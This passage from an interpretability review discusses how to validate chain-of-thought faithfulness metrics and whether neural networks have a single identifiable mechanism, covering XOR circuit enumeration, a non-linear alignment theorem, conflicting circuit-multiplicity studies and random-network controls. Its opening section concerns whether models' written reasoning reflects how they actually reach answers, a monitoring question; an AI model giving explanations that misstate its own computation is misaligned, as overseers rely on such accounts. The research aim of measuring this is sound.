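Training can also increase mentions, as it did in Cheah and colleagues' study. If researchers then tested for general faithfulness with the same kind of inserted word, they would be measuring the behaviour they had trained. The study's mixed transfer between random words and hints is better evidence because it shows how far that behaviour extended.

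### What would vindicate or sink a metric

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared six methods for analysing chains of thought on seven tasks, and none was best on all of them. They ask for such tasks to have labels someone else could reproduce from scratch. Random boxes meet that requirement, but the experts' labels in FaithCoT-Bench are harder to defend because they changed so much between versions.

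Researchers could test a metric convincingly by training pairs of models that give the same answers for different reasons, then confirming the difference with questions on which the two should disagree. The reasons should come from training, not from a sentence in the prompt. The two models' explanations should be equally plausible and about equally long, so that a metric can't succeed based on how they read. A metric that picked the right explanation 80% or 90% of the time, across several models and ways of instilling the reason, would deserve some trust.

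If a metric stayed near 0.5 on thousands of such pairs, or regularly scored the wrong explanation higher, researchers should stop treating it as a measure of faithfulness. The test that replaces the chain with dots already comes close to failing, since it scored 0.28 on Gemma's facts, where the edits appeared to work. The inserted-word test has not failed in this way, because its scores of zero came mostly from ties. A fair trial of it would insert words that matter to one edited copy and not to the other.

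Even if a metric had passed, that would have shown only that it can identify which fact a model relied on. To show that it could detect Claude's mistake about addition, researchers would need models that reach the same sums by different, known methods and can explain those methods in words. The compiled networks use known methods but can't write explanations, and nobody fully knows how the edited chatbots compute their answers.

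## Whether a network has a single mechanism to find

If several incompatible mechanisms pass every test, a network may not have a single mechanism to find. Researchers usually assume that it has exactly one. They write about "the" circuit for a task and blame their methods when a search fails. If that assumption is wrong, anyone with access could still check the network's weights and activations, but there might be no further fact about which algorithm they carry out. A described mechanism would then have no ground truth to match.

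### Every explanation of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* investigates this with networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. It calls two explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour in the same kind of terms but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build exclusive-or from simpler logic gates. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

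The researchers first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network on its own, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, keeping only the readings that fit the activations at every step. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such readings, for a total of about 45,500.

One neuron can support several readings because its function depends on which activations we count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if "on" means anything above 0.3, and AND if it means anything above 0.7. We could cover both readings by saying that the neuron counts how many inputs are 1, but the study allowed only logic gates. Some of the 45,500 readings may therefore be partial versions of a richer description rather than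 rivals.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for exclusive-or and looking for where the network might implement them. They tried every set of neurons that might hold the intermediate results and scored each placement by interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 placements with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. (These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing.) Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This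 gives some reason to think that networks trained on more tasks have fewer alternative explanations.

The researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It was too big to search fully, so they counted circuits only in its small final part and found 3,209. The whole network has at least that many if its first part contains a working circuit to join them to. The first part does contain one if all of it counts as a circuit, but this is uncertain if a circuit has to leave something out.

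### Two mechanisms at once

Some of this variety has an ordinary cause. A network can contain several parts that could each do the job alone, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls overdetermination. Take an invented network for exclusive-or with four hidden units, which outputs 1 whenever

$$h_1 + h_2 + 2h_3 + 2h_4 > 1.5$$

The last three columns give the total on the left for the whole network and for each pair of units by itself.

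| Inputs | $h_1$: at least one | $h_2$: not both | $h_3$: only the first | $h_4$: only the second | All four | $h_1$ and $h_2$ | $h_3$ and $h_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Either pair gives every answer correctly on its own, so a search would return two perfect circuits that use different algorithms. Yet the true account of this network is that it runs both algorithms at once and either is enough. A researcher could discover this by intervening. Fixing $h_1$ at 0 changes no answers, and neither does fixing $h_3$ and $h_4$ at 0, but fixing all three at 0 makes the network fail.

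Finding two perfect circuits may only show that "a part that can perform the task alone" is a poor definition of a mechanism. It doesn't prove that there is no fact about what the mechanism is.

### Aligning any network with any algorithm

A different problem arises when researchers are free to choose how they read the activations. To test an algorithm with interchange interventions, they need a map, $\phi$, that turns the activations of a layer into new coordinates and assigns some of those coordinates to each variable. They swap the coordinates for one variable, $a$, and then reverse the map:

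$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_b) \text{ with the coordinates for } a \text{ taken from } \phi(h_s)\big)$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the two inputs, and $h'$ replaces $h_b$ in the network. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map, in effect a rotation, but the theory behind the method doesn't require the map to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, some map aligns any network perfectly with any algorithm for the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

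1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long. This is true of texts.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that would produce it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The map can act like an enormous lookup table. Under the second assumption, the activations identify the input, so the table can list the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. Under the third, the table can also list, for every swap, activations that make the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The table then carries out the whole algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each output.

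The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They used models from Pythia, a family of open language models, and sentences like the one about John and Mary. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. For a model with 410 million weights, a flexible map scored close to 100% both before training and throughout it, although the model only started to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The theorem doesn't cover the untrained model, which fails the fifth assumption.

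A flexible map scored low when the test sentences used names that weren't in its training data, which suggests that it had partly memorised the names. On a task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, no flexible map scored above about 50% for an algorithm that stores the first input. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited capacity.

### What simpler maps restore

Restricting the maps makes it possible for an algorithm to fail the test. In the Pythia experiment, the score with a linear map rose roughly as the model's own performance improved. On the equality task, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, while flexible maps were almost perfect at all three layers for the algorithms that compare the inputs.

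Allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store variables linearly, which isn't always true. Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices for numbers, which suggests that storage can be more complicated. Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to decide case by case, and say they can't formally justify preferring the linear results. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the maps may have learned some of the task themselves.

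Restricting the map does not make the explanation unique either. The exclusive-or study placed each variable on whole neurons, which is stricter than allowing any linear map, and still found 159 perfect placements. Requiring simple maps lets a researcher reject bad explanations, but more than one good explanation may remain. Testing the map on unfamiliar names has a similar effect, without assuming anything about how the network stores information.

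### Different circuits that do the same thing

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can extract many and compare them. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this for a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The model reads five random words and a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to predict the sixth. The task is the same for rare and common words, so a special circuit for rare words would be surprising.

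They divided words into four groups by how often they appear in Pythia's training data, and added a fifth, mixed group. For each group, they extracted three circuits from each of five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights, 75 circuits in total. They used a search program called ACDC, which goes through a model's connections one by one and removes those that barely affect its output.

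The circuits looked different. In the largest model, two circuits for the same group of words shared on average 38.5% of the connections that appeared in either, compared with 36.6% for two circuits for different groups. Word frequency therefore had a small effect, and most of the variation came from repeating the search with new words.

To find out whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in the circuits for all five groups. They then added the connections found for only one group, and measured how much accuracy improved on that group and on the others:

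$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other groups}}{\text{gain on the group's own words}}$$

If the connections found only for rare words had a function specific to those words, the ratio would be well below 100%. It was 81% in the smallest model and 97% in the largest. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also indicated that the models' internal representations were interchangeable between groups. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement found the same pattern.

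A method's finding that circuits are interchangeable is informative only if the method can also detect when they are not. To test this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, removing components showed that the two rules relied on different parts, and the method correctly detected the difference.

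The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for the rarer words scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits for the more common words scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and including most of the connections in the common-word circuits. They didn't look for differences between positions in the text or between features inside a component.

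### Defensible choices that change the conclusion

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It starts from the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk systems. If a company files a circuit as evidence, a second analyst using the same tool on the same system should reach a compatible conclusion.

Mahale tested this on GPT-2 small with the sentences about John and Mary. The study varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to score connections, what to put in place of removed activations and how to measure faithfulness. Every option came from published software. One option crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers were responsible and how many components were involved.

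The main result is the chance that two combinations, picked at random, disagree:

$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N} \cdot \frac{n_c - 1}{N - 1}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of combinations that lead to statement $c$, and $N$ is the total number of combinations. The chance was 73.2%. The most common statement, that the early layers were responsible, came from 41.1% of the combinations, and the next, that the late layers were responsible, came from 28.5%. The choice of faithfulness measure had the most influence, but the chance was still 59.4% when everyone used the same measure.

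Some of the disagreement arose because the circuits varied in size, from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only the layers they pointed to, the statements differed in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. The real circuits therefore carried some information.

Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable by checking whether they got the same sentences right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3% of sentences on average, barely more than chance would produce (Cohen's kappa was 0.015). Mahale concludes that the circuits can't be versions of a single mechanism.

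### Why the two studies disagree

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Task | Copying a word, with a check on verb agreement | Naming the right person |
| What varied | The words | The analyst's choices |
| Number of circuits | 75 | 7,561, of which 3,218 were distinct |
| Connections shared by two circuits | 37% to 79% on average, depending on the model | 4% for the median pair |
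| Test of interchangeability | Moving connections, changing the words, swapping activations | Whether circuits get the same sentences right |
| Main result | 81% to 97% of the gain transfers | Agreement close to chance |

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the low overlap is partly due to differences in circuit size. Even if a circuit with 10,000 connections contains every connection in a circuit with 10, the two overlap by only 0.1%, and such mismatched pairs make up 18% of the pairs in Mahale's study.

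Many of Mahale's circuits also worked badly. A third of them had only 10 connections, and these got about 51% of sentences right, close to the rate for guessing between two names. Circuits that hardly perform the task will disagree whether or not the full model has a single mechanism. All of Makou and colleagues' circuits recovered at least 80% of their model's accuracy, except in the smallest model.

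The largest of Mahale's circuits were right about 95% of the time, but their low kappa is also weak evidence that they work differently. Two circuits with that accuracy would agree on about 90.5% of sentences even if their mistakes were unrelated, and Mahale's agreed on 92%. Kappa was low because the circuits rarely made the same mistakes, and we can infer little from that about how they got the other sentences right.

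Mahale's finding about the statements is harder to dismiss, because tiny circuits don't fully explain it. Among circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 connections, more than half of all pairs still led to different statements. At 5,000 connections and above, the statements all agreed, but so did those for random circuits, because circuits that large involve nearly every component.

Makou and colleagues kept most of the analyst's choices fixed. Moving ACDC's threshold for removing connections to a neighbouring setting changed the circuits' size by a factor of two or three, but changed transfer efficiency by at most 5.5 percentage points. Changing the search method mattered far more. In the larger models, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while equally small circuits from a gradient-based method recovered only 2% to 15%. Mahale's circuits came from the same family of gradient-based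 methods, which may explain some of the disagreement, although such methods reproduced GPT-2's behaviour well in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

Together, the studies suggest that a model can have one mechanism for a task even when every search finds a different set of connections. They also suggest that a conclusion drawn from a single circuit, such as "the early layers do this", may depend on the analyst's settings.

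### Findings in untrained networks

Researchers can also find a mechanism even when training has not produced one. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to this case, in which a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. The paper collects examples from most kinds of method. Maps of the pixels that mattered to an image classifier can still look sensible after researchers randomise its weights, and circuit searches have found many incompatible circuits in random networks. Sutter and colleagues' alignments with untrained models are another example.

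Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation vector from a few features. Here it had 64 times as many features to choose from as the vector had entries, and could use 32 at a time. A language model described each feature after seeing text that activated it, then was scored on how well it could use that description to recognise which marked words really activated the feature.

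Heap and colleagues did this for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and for copies with random weights. The two sets of scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. But scores fell to about chance in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, so not everything passes the test.

The features in the random networks were real. One of them responded to the word "papers" and was correctly described as doing so. A network with random weights still carries information about which word it is processing, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. But it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned something about papers.

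The scores didn't reflect one difference between the trained and random networks. In later layers, the trained models' features responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while the random networks' features mostly responded to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders can find learned features in trained models, but argue that a good description score doesn't show that a feature was learned.

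### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as an estimate, which researchers infer from limited data and test against specific alternatives. The simplest alternative is that the finding has nothing to do with training. Researchers can test this by counting how many randomised copies of the network do as well as the original. With $B$ copies, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

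The copies can also keep some of what the network learned. Scrambling a single block tests whether the finding depends on what that block learned, and using a partly trained copy tests whether it depends on later training. These tests don't require retraining the network if the method analyses a finished one. Barez and colleagues report that other researchers have also called for higher standards, and cite recent arguments that interpretability should produce claims others can refute and reproduce.

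Random copies can't help when several explanations fit the trained network equally well. For that problem, the paper suggests reporting every explanation that the evidence allows, for example with Bayes' rule:

$$P(e \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid e)\, P(e)$$

The probability of an explanation after an experiment depends on its probability beforehand and on how well it predicted the data. For the network that adds three digits, suppose we start by giving equal probability to the three hypotheses about which two it adds first. The swap for which all three predict 12 leaves each at one third, but the swap for which they predict 7, 10 and 15 could decide between them with a single result. If two explanations predict the same result for every swap, more data will never change their relative odds, and we should report both.

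In the paper's terms, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one with the lowest error on the chosen questions. To get a unique explanation, researchers can ask more questions or consider fewer kinds of explanation. Asking fewer questions doesn't help, because dropping a question can add perfect explanations but can't rule any out. If researchers consider fewer kinds of explanation, the uniqueness comes partly from their own assumption, and they should tell readers so.

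### Whether several explanations are a problem

The criteria behind these results may be too loose, but tightening them by preferring the simplest explanation would not always leave just one. Many circuits tied for simplest in the exclusive-or experiments, and if a network has two halves that mirror each other, neither half is simpler.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests that a more promising approach is to require an explanation to account for the whole network, including the parts outside the mechanism it describes. In the invented four-unit network, this requirement would reject each pair of units as a complete explanation and accept only the account that includes both pairs. It is unclear whether anyone could apply the requirement to a large model, because many questions about a network's mechanism are computationally very hard.

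Others think explanations can differ because they describe a network at different levels. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Makou and colleagues' circuits fit this view well. They differ in their connections, but most share a well-known copying mechanism, in which some attention heads attend to the previous word and others use this to find an earlier match and copy what came next. The circuits for all five groups contained between 85% and 100% of that mechanism. For the copying task, there seems to be a ground truth about the roles of these heads even if there is none about the exact set of connections.

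Those who judge explanations by their use can go further and say that several explanations do no harm if they agree on what matters, but what matters depends on the user. Suppose a model can infer an applicant's gender from either the first name or the pronouns, and either is enough to bias its decision. A circuit for names and a circuit for pronouns might predict its decisions on ordinary applications equally well, so someone who only wants to predict those decisions could use either. A developer who removed only the pathway for names would not remove the bias. If two analysts attribute a network's behavior to opposite ends of the network, as many of Mahale's analysts would have done, they can't both be giving a regulator useful documentation.

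Experiments could help decide between these replies. Researchers could extract circuits with many different methods, discard any that don't reproduce the model's behaviour, and compare circuits of similar size. They could then use each circuit to predict the effects of interventions that weren't used to find it. If the predictions agreed, the differences between the circuits would be as harmless as those between the two versions of mechanics. If they disagreed, running the interventions would show which circuits were wrong, and stricter criteria could narrow the choice. If incompatible circuits still gave the same predictions for every intervention anyone could devise, it would be hard to say what a true account of the connections would add.

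Mahale's combinations would also be worth running on a network whose circuit is known, such as one from InterpBench. If the statements varied as much there, the methods would be the cause, because that network has a right answer. As of August 2026, Mahale planned a simpler follow-up, repeating the study on the 160-million-weight Pythia model that Makou and colleagues also used. If the statements vary less on Pythia, some of the disagreement between the studies probably comes from GPT-2.
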